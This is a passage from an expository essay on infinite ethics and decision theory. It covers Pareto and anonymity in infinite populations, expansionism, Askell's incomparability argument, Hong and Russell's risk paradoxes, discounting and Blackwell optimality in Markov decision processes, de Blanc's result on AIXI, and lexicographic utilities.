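The overtaking criterion and Ord's hyperreal sums both add up utilities from the first period onwards, but the people in an infinite universe have no natural order. We can number them in infinitely many ways, and nothing about them makes one numbering correct. Places have distances between them, but space has no first place from which to start adding. It's also unclear whether we should add over places at all, because according to most moral theories, how well people fare matters and where they live doesn't.

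### People, places and permutations

A variant of a hotel example from Bostrom shows how much depends on this. One person lives on each of the planets 1, 2, 3, …, and everyone is either happy (utility 1) or miserable (utility −1). Compare three worlds:

- B: 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, …
- A: 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, …, with the same people as B. Everyone is exactly as happy as in B, but many of them live on different planets.
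- C: 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, …, with everyone on the same planet as in B. The people on planets 2, 5, 8 and so on are happy instead of miserable.

World A is possible because B contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, which is enough to fill either pattern.

Suppose Pareto also implies that two worlds are equally good if every location has the same utility in both. Then if the locations are people, A and B are equally good, and C is better than both. If the locations are places, A and C are equally good, and both are better than B. If we are indifferent to every permutation of utilities, including infinite ones, all three worlds are equally good. Pareto for people, Pareto for places, and indifference to permutations therefore give three different rankings, and no two of these principles are compatible.

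Ranking worlds by times can conflict even more sharply with ranking them by people. *Infinite utility* (Cain 1995) describes cases in which one action has produced more utility up to every point in time, but the other produces more for each individual. For example, suppose person n is happy before day n and miserable forever after. On any day, only finitely many people are miserable and infinitely many are happy. If person n is instead miserable before day n and happy forever after, every day is worse but every life is better.

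We saw that Pareto conflicts with indifference to all infinite rearrangements, a result that Ord credits to a 1998 paper by Luc Lauwers. Making one miserable person in B happy, for instance, improves B, but the result is still a permutation of B. Vallentyne (2001) describes such a permutation for the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … in *Infinity in ethics*. It moves every 0 two positions to the right, the first 1 one position to the left, and the remaining 1s two positions to the left. This gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which differs from the original only in the first entry. Finite anonymity avoids the conflict because finitely many swaps can't turn a world into a Pareto improvement on itself.

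Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero responded in 2000 by giving up Pareto. They imagine a world with one person at each integer utility level, and then raise everyone by one unit. There is still exactly one person at each level, so they conclude that the world is no better. They think only the pattern of value matters, and their principle, Isomorphism, holds that any two worlds with the same pattern are equally good.

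Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, defend Pareto with an argument from three weaker principles:

1. Start with everyone at 0 and raise one person to 1. The totals are finite, so we can compare them as usual, and the second world is better.
2. Now raise everyone else to 1. Nobody loses, so this can't make things worse. A world with everyone at 1 is therefore better than a world with everyone at 0.
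3. Adding the same utilities to both worlds, person by person, shouldn't change their order. (They call this Zero Independence.) Add the world with one person at each whole number. It follows that raising everyone in that world by one unit improves it.

Hamkins and Montero accept the first two principles, so the dispute is about Zero Independence. This principle is natural for anyone who thinks that only gains and losses matter. But it requires matching each person in one world with the same person in the other, and someone who cares only about the overall pattern has no reason to do that. The argument is therefore convincing for utilitarians who think that what happens to particular people matters, but it doesn't refute Hamkins and Montero's view.

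### Gains and losses without an order

In 1997, Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a rule that doesn't need locations to have an order. Roughly, world U is better than world V if every finite set of locations is part of a larger finite set on which U has the higher total, and U's total stays higher whichever further locations we add. Let G be the sum of all gains from having U instead of V, and L the sum of all losses. Lauwers and Vallentyne prove that the rule is equivalent to saying that U is better if G is greater than L. They add that the worlds are equally good if G and L are equal and finite. If both are infinite, the rule doesn't rank the worlds.

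With people as the locations, the rule makes A and B equally good and C better than B. But it can't compare A with a neutral world in which everyone is at 0, because there are infinitely many gains of 1 and infinitely many losses of 1. Numbering the people doesn't help, because the ranking then depends on the order chosen. If we list A's people by planet, the running totals are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, … and A overtakes the neutral world. If we list the same people in the order in which they live in B, the totals are 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2, … and the neutral world overtakes A.

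This is also why Ord's method doesn't cover a bare set of persons. He says he can't see how to apply it there. A hyperreal sum would require two arbitrary choices, a numbering of the people and an ultrafilter. Lauwers and Vallentyne show that whenever G and L are both infinite, some choices put U ahead and others put V ahead. If we accept only verdicts that hold for all choices, and ignore infinitesimal differences, we get back the rule about gains and losses. So the hyperreals add nothing to the ranking, just as they added nothing to the overtaking criterion for streams.

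Lauwers and Vallentyne think the unranked pairs are truly incomparable. They assume that if one world is better than another, it stays better after we transfer utility from people above 0 to people below 0, even infinitely many times, as long as no one moves past 0. Suppose A were better than the neutral world. We could pair each happy person with a miserable one, leaving one miserable person out, and transfer one unit within each pair. Everyone would then be at 0 except one person at −1. By the assumption, this world would still be better than the neutral one, which is absurd. They don't defend the assumption at length, and a reader who thinks A is obviously better than the neutral world could reject it.

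### Expanding regions of space

Vallentyne and Kagan also give a stronger rule for locations with a natural order or distance. It uses bounded regions instead of arbitrary finite sets, so U is better if it stays ahead on every large enough region. Wilkinson (2021) defends a version of this approach, called expansionism, that uses positions in spacetime as the locations. Expansionism ranks A above the neutral world and B below it, because every three neighbouring planets total 1 in A and −1 in B.

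Expansionism violates Pareto over people, because it ranks A above B although nobody is better off in A. Bostrom considers this a serious departure from classical utilitarianism, in which it doesn't matter where people live, but he allows that it may be tolerable if confined to infinite cases.

He also objects that a ranking of worlds isn't enough to determine how we should choose under uncertainty. Suppose an action leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise, and the alternative is the neutral world. Knowing that A is better than neutral and B is worse doesn't determine how high p must be for the action to be better. Arntzenius (2014) deals with this by comparing expected utilities at each location instead of the utilities themselves. On planets 1, 2 and 3 the expected utilities are 1, 2p − 1 and −1, and this pattern repeats forever. Each group of three sums to 2p − 1, so the gamble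 is better than the neutral world if p is above ½.

### Averages and the need for an origin

Averages give the same threshold. Bostrom discusses the value-density of a world, which is the limit of the average value per unit of spacetime in a sphere as the sphere grows around some point. Marcus Pivato has also developed an average-based approach. In our example, the average per planet is ⅓ in A and −⅓ in B, and we can multiply these numbers by probabilities. However, as with streams, a gain to a single person doesn't change the average. A world also has a value-density only if every starting point gives the same limit, which requires value to be spread fairly evenly. If we average over people without using their locations, the result depends on how we number them. By listing more happy or more miserable people earlier, we can give A's population any average from −1 to 1.

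Ord's sums can change when a single person gains. If the sum starts at planet 1, A is worth about ω/3 and B about −ω/3, and making one person happy adds exactly 2. To extend the method to three dimensions, Ord adds up the utility in a cube or sphere that grows around an origin. If utility has the same density ρ everywhere, the total for the cube is 8ρω³, since its sides have length 2ω.

But physical space has no privileged origin, and moving the origin can change the answer. Suppose that utility has density 1 everywhere on one side of an infinite plane and −1 everywhere on the other. A cube with sides of length 2ω centred on the plane has a total utility of 0. If we move the centre one unit into the good side, the good part of the cube is ω + 1 units thick and the bad part ω − 1, so the total is 2 · (2ω)² = 8ω², and the same world counts as infinitely good. Bostrom's own version centres the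 region on the decision-maker, so two people on opposite sides of the plane could disagree about whether this world is better than an empty one, even if they shared all their values and beliefs. Vallentyne and Kagan's stronger rule doesn't need a centre, but it leaves this world unranked against an empty one, because a region can always grow further into either side.

### Askell's argument for incomparability

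All the rules based on places let a world's spatial pattern affect its value. Amanda Askell argued in her 2018 thesis, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, that this conflicts with Pareto over people, and that most infinite worlds are incomparable. Besides Pareto and transitivity, she assumes that a world's people could be rearranged, and that the ranking of two worlds doesn't depend on which people live in them. An argument of this kind can start by supposing that two worlds, A and B, have entirely different inhabitants, and that A is at least as good as B.

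1. Rearrange A's people, without changing anyone's utility, so that their world looks like B. Rearrange B's people so that theirs looks like A. By Pareto, each new world is as good as the one it came from.
2. So a world that looks like B is at least as good as one that looks like A. This pair differs from B and A only in who the people are. Therefore B is also at least as good as A, and the two are equally good.
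3. Now make one miserable person in B happy. The result is better than B, and so better than A.
4. But we can rearrange the people of this improved world so that it looks exactly like B again. As B and A are equally good, the improved world must also be as good as A. This contradicts step 3.

So A isn't at least as good as B, and by the same argument B isn't at least as good as A. The argument doesn't use numbers to measure the value of a world, so hyperreal values don't affect it. A supporter of expansionism can reject the argument at step 1 by denying that moving people leaves a world's value unchanged.

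The table compares the approaches. The middle columns concern worlds with the same people.

| Approach | A over B | C over B | A over B, with different people in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses by person (Lauwers and Vallentyne) | equal | better | not covered |
| Expanding regions (Wilkinson) | better | better | better |
| Average per planet | +⅔ | +⅔ | +⅔ |
| Hyperreal sum from planet 1 | about +⅔ω | about +⅔ω | about +⅔ω |
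| Askell's assumptions | equal | better | incomparable |
| Isomorphism over people (Hamkins and Montero) | equal | equal | equal |

### When outcomes are uncertain as well

Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, show that the problem gets worse when an infinite population faces risk. In their first example, a hotel has one guest in each of the rooms 1, 2, 3, …. The owner can play a single St Petersburg game for all the guests, giving each of them 2ᵏ units if the first heads comes on toss k, or he can guarantee 2ⁿ units to the guest in room n. The game has infinite expected utility for each guest, so it seems better than any guaranteed amount. But whatever k is, the guarantee gives less than the game to only the first k − 1 guests, and it gives infinitely many others at least 2ᵏ units more. So the game seems better for every guest, even though it also seems certain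 to have the worse overall outcome.

Hyperreal totals don't resolve this. If we add toss by toss, the game is worth ω to each guest, so its total over ω rooms is ω². The guaranteed amounts add up to 2 + 4 + 8 + … = 2^(ω+1) − 2, which is far larger. The guarantee therefore ranks higher by hyperreal total, although the game is worth ω to every actual guest and the guarantee is worth only a finite amount.

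One could blame the unbounded utilities, but Hong and Russell's second example gives nobody more than one cake. The guests form a Red Team and a Blue Team, and each team has cohorts of 2, 16, 512, … people (2 to the power n² in cohort n). There are two options:

- One Team Wins: a coin toss picks a team. We then toss a second coin until it lands heads, and if this takes n tosses, everyone in cohort n of that team gets a cake.
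- Both Teams Can Win: if the second coin takes n + 1 tosses, everyone in cohort n of both teams gets a cake. If it lands heads at once, nobody does.

Each person in cohort n has a chance of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of a cake under either option. Yet One Team Wins always hands out more cakes:

| Tosses needed | One Team Wins | Both Teams Can Win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 512 | 32 |

Their Theorem 1 generalises the example. It shows that four principles are inconsistent:

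- Ex Ante Pareto: an option that is at least as good for every person is at least as good overall.
- Statewise Dominance: an option whose outcome is better in every possible state is better.
- Interpersonal Compensation: for any benefits to finitely many people, there are benefits to finitely many other people that would be better overall.
- Stochastic Compensation: if a person would get a benefit in some event, then for any event at least as probable, there is some benefit that would be at least as good for her to get in that event instead.

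The proof builds two options, X and Y:

1. Divide the possibilities into events E₁, F₁, E₂, F₂, …, where Eₙ and Fₙ each have probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Then Eₙ is exactly as probable as Eₙ₊₁ and Fₙ₊₁ together, and so is Fₙ.
2. Let Y benefit one group of people in E₁ and another in F₁. X gives them nothing in these events, but pays both groups in E₂ and F₂. By Stochastic Compensation, some payment makes X at least as good for each of them.
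3. In E₂, let Y benefit a new group by enough to outweigh everything X pays out there, and do the same in F₂ with another new group. Interpersonal Compensation makes this possible. X then pays these groups in E₃ and F₃, and so on.
4. X is at least as good as Y for every person, so it is at least as good overall by Ex Ante Pareto. But Y has a better outcome in every event, so it is better by Statewise Dominance.

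None of this requires benefits to be numbers, or different people's benefits to share a scale. Theorem 2 doesn't require numerical probabilities either, only that some events be at least as probable as others and that events can be split evenly, as by a coin toss. Hyperreal utilities and infinitesimal probabilities therefore don't avoid the result unless they make one of the principles false. Hong and Russell note that even a theory that shrinks very small probabilities to infinitesimals satisfies Stochastic Compensation.

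The result depends on which lotteries are allowed, because the proof uses infinitely many events. If every option has only finitely many possible outcomes, all four principles are compatible. To satisfy them, we can calculate each person's expected gain or loss, then compare total gains with total losses as Lauwers and Vallentyne do. But as with the St Petersburg gamble, it is hard to justify this restriction as more than a convenience.

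Hong and Russell find serious drawbacks in rejecting any of these principles. They call violations of Statewise Dominance "pretty devastating", since a choice that is certain to turn out worse can hardly be the better one, and they list Bostrom and Arntzenius among those whose views violate it. One could reject Stochastic Compensation by ignoring possibilities that are too strange, such as very long runs of tails. But a person just at the threshold of strangeness would then be better off with a chance of one cake than with twice that chance of a hundred cakes. Interpersonal Compensation follows from finite anonymity together with Pareto, so rejecting it means either giving some people more weight than others or refusing to balance one person's losses against other people's gains. If such balancing is never allowed, saving a drowning child doesn't make the world better if the rescuer muddies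 her shoes.

That leaves Ex Ante Pareto, which someone who cares only about the overall pattern of welfare has independent reasons to reject. But the proof doesn't depend on the individuals being people, so the four principles are still inconsistent if we replace people with places. A supporter of expansionism who has already given up Pareto over people must therefore either accept that an option can be worse overall even if its prospects are at least as good at every place, or give up one of the other three principles.

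## Does discounting solve the problem for an agent that acts without end?

An agent that acts forever faces the same divergent sums as a planner with endless generations. Economists and computer scientists usually avoid them by discounting, which multiplies the reward of each further period by another factor of γ. If every reward r₀, r₁, r₂, … lies between −R and R, and γ is at least 0 but below 1, then the discounted total

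r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

lies between −R/(1−γ) and R/(1−γ), because R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, for example, no future is worth more than 100.

Ord notes that this guarantee depends on a limit on the utility of each period. Suppose the reward in period t is 2ᵗ. The discounted terms are then (2γ)ᵗ, and their sum is finite only if γ is below ½. The sum is 5 when γ = 0.4, but it is 1 + 1 + 1 + … when γ = 0.5. For any positive γ, rewards of 1/γᵗ make the sum diverge, so no positive discount factor works for every stream.

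Discounting also leaves the expected value of a St Petersburg gamble infinite if the gamble pays out immediately. If each toss takes one period and the prize comes at the end, the expected discounted value is γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ), which is finite. But raising the prizes from 2ⁿ to (2/γ)ⁿ makes it infinite again.

### Koopmans's case and Ramsey's objection

Avoiding infinite sums isn't the only reason to discount. In 1960 Koopmans derived discounting from axioms about preferences. A simplified version of the argument shows where the discount factor comes from:

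1. Suppose that each period contributes separately to a stream's value, which has the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … with positive weights.
2. Assume stationarity, so that removing a first period that two streams share doesn't affect their ranking. The weights w₂, w₃, w₄, … must then give the same ranking as w₁, w₂, w₃, …, so each weight is the same multiple γ of the one before.
3. The stream (1, 1, 1, …) must have a finite value, so γ is below 1.

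*The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) quotes Ramsey's 1928 complaint that discounting the utilities of future generations is "ethically indefensible". With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per year, a benefit a century from now counts for about 0.6% of the same benefit today, so saving one person now outweighs saving 160 people then. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) contrasts the views of Ramsey and the philosopher Patrick Suppes with those of Koopmans and the economist Kenneth Arrow.

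A common reply to Ramsey is that impartiality would require too much sacrifice from people living now. Without discounting, a permanent gain of a thousandth of a unit per period outweighs any finite sacrifice today, so the first generations might have to give up almost everything. This is a real difficulty, but giving priority to the worse off could also address it, without making anyone count for less because of when they were born.

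The risk of extinction is a different kind of reason to discount. If the world has a 1% chance of ending after each period, the expected undiscounted total equals a discounted total with γ = 0.99. This treats generations equally, but as we saw, the expected total can still be infinite if we don't know how large the risk is.

Rizza regards discounting as an artefact of the real numbers, and step 3 partly supports him, since it is the only step that requires a finite value. He first shows how discounting works for streams with finitely many utility levels, the highest being r, by giving period n a weight of a⁻ⁿ for some a above 1. His printed formula contains two errors. It multiplies by aⁿ instead of a⁻ⁿ, so the series can diverge, and it gives the upper bound as r·eᵃ. For positive r, the correct bound is

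r + r/a + r/a² + … = r·a/(a−1)

which is the earlier bound with γ = 1/a. For r = 1 and a = 2, it is 2, while the printed bound is about 7.4. The errors don't affect his argument, which is that we can avoid discounting by adding up utilities to an infinite period H. But these sums can violate stationarity, as an example below shows, so dropping step 3 in this way means giving up step 2 as well.

### Four ways to judge a policy

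Computer scientists usually describe an agent's choices over time with a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so the agent makes the same choice whenever it returns to that state. If there are finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many stationary policies (leaving aside those that involve random choices).

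Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, compare three of these criteria, and total reward is also common:

- Discounted optimality: for a given γ below 1, the policy has the highest expected discounted total from every state.
- Total-reward optimality: the same with γ = 1. This works for tasks that end, but otherwise the totals may be infinite or undefined.
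- Average optimality: the policy has the highest long-run average reward per period.
- Blackwell optimality: the policy is discounted-optimal for every γ close enough to 1. The statistician David Blackwell introduced this idea in 1962.

Whether an agent should maximise discounted, total or average reward depends on how its preferences satisfy an axiom that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) calls Temporal γ-Indifference. The axiom is roughly that adding the same first step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, which may vary from step to step.

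An example from Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, shows how the criteria differ. With the rewards halved, an agent makes one choice and then alternates forever between two states, one of which pays 1 and the other 0. Her choice determines the first reward and which of the two states comes next:

- First option: (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)
- Second option: (c, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

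If c = 0, these are the two alternating streams that we have met before. Their averages are both ½. Their discounted values are 1/(1−γ²) and γ/(1−γ²), so the first is ahead by

(1−γ)/(1−γ²) = 1/(1+γ)

which tends to ½ as γ approaches 1. As we saw, their hyperreal sums are equal if the ultrafilter makes the set of even positions large. Otherwise the first is higher by 1. The table shows the first option's lead over the second for several values of c.

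| Criterion | c = 0 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.5 | c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overtaking | unranked | unranked | unranked | worse |
| Hyperreal sum up to ω | 1 or 0 | 0.6 or −0.4 | 0.5 or −0.5 | −999 or −1,000 |
| Limit of the discounted lead | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −999.5 |
| Blackwell optimality | better | better | better | worse |

Jonsson and Voorneveld use a version of overtaking in which a stream only has to stay level or ahead, so they rank the first option higher when c = 0. Their version also fails to rank the options when c is between 0 and 1, and in that case no policy is optimal by the overtaking criterion. The average has the opposite defect of making both choices optimal even when one yields 1,000 at the start.

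Averages can also change abruptly. Suppose an agent earns 1 per period until she breaks a machine, after which she earns nothing. Her average is 1 if she never breaks it, but 0 if she has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking it in each period, because she will almost certainly break it eventually. With γ = 0.99, her discounted value is almost the same in both cases.

The case c = 0.4 shows why Rizza's sums can violate stationarity. If H is odd, the first option is ahead by 0.6, and if H is even, it is behind by 0.4. Adding the same first period to both streams delays their original rewards by one period, so a sum up to H includes one fewer period of the original streams, which reverses the ranking.

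### Why no ultrafilter is needed

In a finite decision process, the order of the policies always settles down as γ approaches 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik summarise the proof of Blackwell's theorem:

1. Under a stationary policy, the value of each state is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation for each state.
2. Solving these equations gives each value as a rational function of γ, meaning a ratio of two polynomials.
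3. The difference between two policies' values in a given state is then also a rational function. It is either zero for every γ or zero for only finitely many.
4. There are finitely many policies and states. So there is some γ̄ below 1 after which none of these differences changes sign.
5. A policy that is optimal for one γ above γ̄ is therefore optimal for every higher γ below 1, so it is Blackwell optimal.

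The gap between the running totals of the alternating streams never converges, so their ranking under an ultrafilter depends on whether it contains the set of odd periods or the set of even periods. Discounting avoids this dependence because the discounted values are rational functions of γ, and two rational functions can't keep crossing as γ approaches 1. We can also set γ = 1 − ε for a positive infinitesimal ε and calculate hyperreal values. By the transfer principle, the policies have the same order for every such ε and every ultrafilter.

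We can also write down these infinite values without the hyperreals. With ε = 1 − γ, the two alternating streams are worth

1/(2ε) + ¼ + ε/8 + …

1/(2ε) − ¼ − ε/8 − …

These are Laurent series, which are power series that may include finitely many negative powers such as 1/ε. The coefficient of 1/ε is the long-run average reward. To compare two series when ε is positive and very small, we compare this coefficient first, then the constant term, then the coefficient of ε, and so on, moving to the next only if they tie. The two streams have the same average reward, but the first has a constant term that is larger by ½, so it ranks higher.

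In 1985 Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg used such series to find Blackwell-optimal policies by linear programming, as Richard Smallwood had done in 1966. Their method finishes in finitely many steps and also finds the ranges of γ over which the same policy stays optimal. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that there are only finitely many such ranges.

This doesn't contradict Basu and Mitra's theorem, whose proof needs uncountably many streams. A single finite decision process has only finitely many stationary policies, so from a given starting state a real-valued score can represent any ranking of them. If γ is close enough to 1, the ordinary discounted total is one such score.

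### How close to 1 must the discount factor be?

Suppose an agent can take K units now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and one unit in every later period. The second option is worth γ/(1−γ), so it is better exactly when γ is above K/(K+1). For K = 5 the threshold is 5/6, and for K = 1,000,000 it is about 0.999999. We can therefore find a high enough γ for any one finite problem, but no single γ works for all of them.

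At the threshold, both options are optimal, but only waiting is Blackwell optimal. Solving a discounted problem can therefore give the wrong policy even if a Blackwell-optimal one is among the solutions. To avoid this, Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor, a level above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal and so also average-optimal. They prove that every finite decision process has one. They can also calculate an upper bound for it if all rewards and probabilities are rational, because the roots of a polynomial with known coefficients can't lie arbitrarily close together. With a discount factor above that bound, ordinary methods for discounted problems give average-optimal policies without any assumption about how the states are connected.

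*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) defines a Blackwell threshold for games in which one player tries to minimise what the other tries to maximise. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) proves that a bound on the threshold holds for such a game if it holds for every one-player problem that results from fixing one player's policy.

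The choice of γ also matters for training language models to reason. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers models that get a reward for reaching a correct answer. With γ = 1, only the chance of success counts, so finishing sooner does not increase the expected return. With a lower γ, a policy that finishes sooner but is less accurate may have the higher return. A Blackwell-optimal policy is the shortest among those with the highest chance of success.

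Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time after 100 steps, a second is right 95% of the time after 200 steps, and a third is right 95% of the time after 400. The second is Blackwell optimal. But with γ = 0.999, the first has a discounted value of about 0.81 and the second about 0.78. The second is better than the first only when γ is above roughly 0.9995.

### Limits of discounted sums

Blackwell optimality isn't fully impartial. For every γ below 1, the stream (1, 0, 0, …) is worth more than (0, 1, 0, …), so an agent who uses this criterion prefers to get the unit one period earlier, whereas finite anonymity requires indifference between the two streams.

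Jonsson and Voorneveld restore the tie by looking only at the limit of the discounted difference. In their limit-discounted utilitarianism, u is at least as good as v if

lim inf [(u₁ − v₁) + γ(u₂ − v₂) + γ²(u₃ − v₃) + …] ≥ 0 as γ approaches 1 from below.

As γ tends to 1, the lead of (1, 0, 0, …) over (0, 1, 0, …), which is 1 − γ, tends to zero. The discounted value of a one-unit gain in any single period, with no losses elsewhere, tends to 1. The rule therefore satisfies finite anonymity and Pareto. It also satisfies stationarity. In Jonsson's example, it ranks the first option higher when c is below ½ and the second higher when c is above ½.

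One can also reach the figure of ½ without taking limits of discounted sums. Let u = (1, 0, 1, 0, …), and suppose that putting a reward of c in front of u gives an equally good stream:

1. By stationarity, adding another c in front of both streams keeps them equal. So (c, c, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) is as good as (c, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), and therefore as good as u.
2. The streams (c, c, 1, 0, …) and (1, 0, 1, 0, …) differ only in their first two periods.
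3. Their totals over these two periods must be equal, so 2c = 1 and c = ½.

Jonsson and Voorneveld generalise this into a Compensation Principle. If a stream has a long-run average, we can delay it by one period and fill the gap with that average without loss. Together with Pareto and the condition that adding the same stream to two others doesn't change their ranking, this principle ranks two streams exactly as Jonsson and Voorneveld's rule does whenever the difference between the streams is eventually periodic or has a finite sum.

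Jonsson shows that this kind of rule ranks every pair of streams that stationary policies in finite decision processes can generate. Such a stream is a repeating pattern plus a part with a finite sum. An explicit and complete ranking can therefore satisfy Pareto and finite anonymity on these streams, although no such ranking provably exists for all streams. Restricting the streams removes the obstacle without requiring numbers beyond the reals.

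Outside this class, the limit may not exist. Jonsson and Voorneveld describe a stream that gains one unit in periods 4, 12, 48, 240 and so on, loses one in periods 6, 24, 120 and so on, and is 0 in all other periods. Its running total alternates between 0 and 1, staying at each value for longer and longer, and its discounted value keeps moving between about ¾ and 1 as γ approaches 1. So their rule can't rank it against a stream that has 0.9 in the first period and 0 afterwards.

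### When it is always better to wait

With infinitely many states, there may be no optimal policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent can stop at any time t and receive 1 − 1/t, but gets nothing if she never stops. Without discounting, stopping one period later is always better, so no stopping time is optimal, and never stopping is among the worst options. Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply because the reward depends on how long she has waited, which makes each period a different state.

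Allowing hyperreal stopping times doesn't create a best time to stop. Stopping at an infinite time H would give 1 − 1/H, but by transfer, stopping at H + 1 would give more. Discounting does create a best time, but it depends on γ. The best time is period 8 if γ = 0.98 and period 32 if γ = 0.999. It keeps getting later as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell optimal.

Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, meaning that two histories have nearly the same utility if they are identical for long enough. The utility function in the stopping problem isn't continuous, because a history in which the agent never stops is identical for a million periods to one in which she stops just afterwards and gets almost 1. If there are finitely many possible actions and observations, continuity guarantees an optimal policy. A discounted sum of bounded rewards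 is continuous because the distant future can add only a small amount. The discount weights needn't shrink by a constant factor, as long as their sum is finite.

### Uncertainty over every computable environment

Even when each possible future has a finite value, an agent who doesn't know her environment has to average over infinitely many possibilities. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent from 2000, considers every environment that a computer program can describe and gives simpler ones more weight. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves that such an agent can't use an unbounded utility function under these assumptions:

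- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's description.
- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
- Utility has no upper limit, and a program can recognise finite sequences of perceptions that guarantee arbitrarily large amounts. Every computable utility function with no upper limit meets this condition.

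The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. The proof finds environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink:

1. List all computer programs, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. No computable function keeps up with B. For any computable function f, B(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many n.
2. For each program that outputs a number N, build an environment that repeats everything the agent has seen so far and then shows her perceptions with a utility of at least N, whatever she does.
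3. This environment is hardly more complicated than the program. For the first n programs, its probability is at least 1/f(n), where f is some computable function.
4. For infinitely many n, one of these environments therefore has a utility of at least B(n) and a probability of at least 1/B(n), and so contributes at least 1 to the expected utility. The sum of these contributions is infinite.

Further evidence doesn't help, because these environments fit everything the agent has observed. If utility also has no lower limit in the same sense, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Discounting doesn't help either if individual rewards have no limit, because an environment can offset the discount by giving a reward of N/γᵗ in period t.

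Changing the number system does little to help here. Hyperreal sums would give each policy a value, but this value would depend on the order in which we list the programs. If we instead compare policies by their differences in utility, as Colyvan does with gambles, the gains and losses both add up to infinity. This happens because for an environment that gives a huge reward for one action, there is another, about equally simple, that gives the same reward for a different action.

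De Blanc suggests changing one of the assumptions instead. Utility could depend on the world itself and not only on the agent's perceptions, though the sum might still diverge. Utility could also be uncomputable. De Blanc's example is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's perceptions, which is unbounded but has a finite expected value, though it is hard to see why anyone would want to maximise it. The agent could also consider fewer environments, but this requires a reason to exclude the others completely. De Blanc thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest answer. An earlier version of his result, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), shows that a computable utility function must be bounded for its expected values to converge, as long as the other assumptions stay in place.

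This theorem doesn't affect Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI to general utility functions, because a continuous utility function is bounded when there are finitely many possible actions and observations. They still have to choose how to treat programs the agent considers that stop making predictions after a while. One can interpret this as a chance that the agent dies, or as complete ignorance about what happens next. In the second case, Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst possible continuation.

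The two interpretations can favour different policies even when all values are finite. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the predictions before the reward arrives. The weights of the periods are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the end of the predictions means death, always taking the risk is worth only 2 · (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔. But if it means ignorance, and the lowest possible reward is 1, the agent counts on at least 1 in every period without a prediction. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3 and is the better policy. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing predictions tend to match the chance of death, but they don't think that ignorance by itself justifies assuming the worst.

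## Can an agent's objective make one goal infinitely more important than another?

In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent that interprets missing predictions as death still takes the risky action if the reward is high enough. Some designers would prefer an agent that never makes such a trade because it treats one goal, such as avoiding a disaster, as infinitely more important than all others. Suppose a good day is better than a dull day, and both are infinitely better than a disaster. Like a preference for an infinitely good Heaven, these preferences violate Continuity, so real-valued expected utility can't represent them.

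### Utilities as lists of numbers

We can drop Continuity without giving up expected utility. Hausner proved that the other three axioms still give utilities, in the form of lists compared entry by entry. With these lexicographic utilities, each lottery gets a list of expected values, and a later entry matters only when all earlier ones tie.

*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) describes an example from the economist John Chipman. An investor's first utility is 0 if she goes bankrupt and 1 otherwise, and her second utility rises with her wealth. She therefore minimises the probability of bankruptcy, and uses expected wealth only to choose between portfolios with the same probability of bankruptcy.

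For lotteries over n outcomes, they sketch a proof that shows where the levels come from:

1. Write each lottery as a list of probabilities. If p is better than q, call the difference p − q an improvement. By Independence, sums and positive multiples of improvements point in directions that are also improvements, so together they form a cone that doesn't contain zero.
2. We can therefore find a plane through zero with every improvement on one side of it or on the plane itself, and at least one improvement off the plane. This plane gives the first utility function, whose expected value never falls when a lottery improves.
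3. The improvements on the plane leave the first utility unchanged. They form a smaller cone, and separating it from zero in the same way gives a second utility function for breaking ties.
4. Each step removes at least one dimension. Lotteries over n outcomes have n − 1 dimensions, because the probabilities add up to 1, so we need at most n − 1 utility functions.

Two utility functions are therefore enough for the good day, the dull day and the disaster. With infinitely many outcomes, there may be infinitely many levels unless a further axiom limits their number.

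### Pascal's wager with more than one infinity

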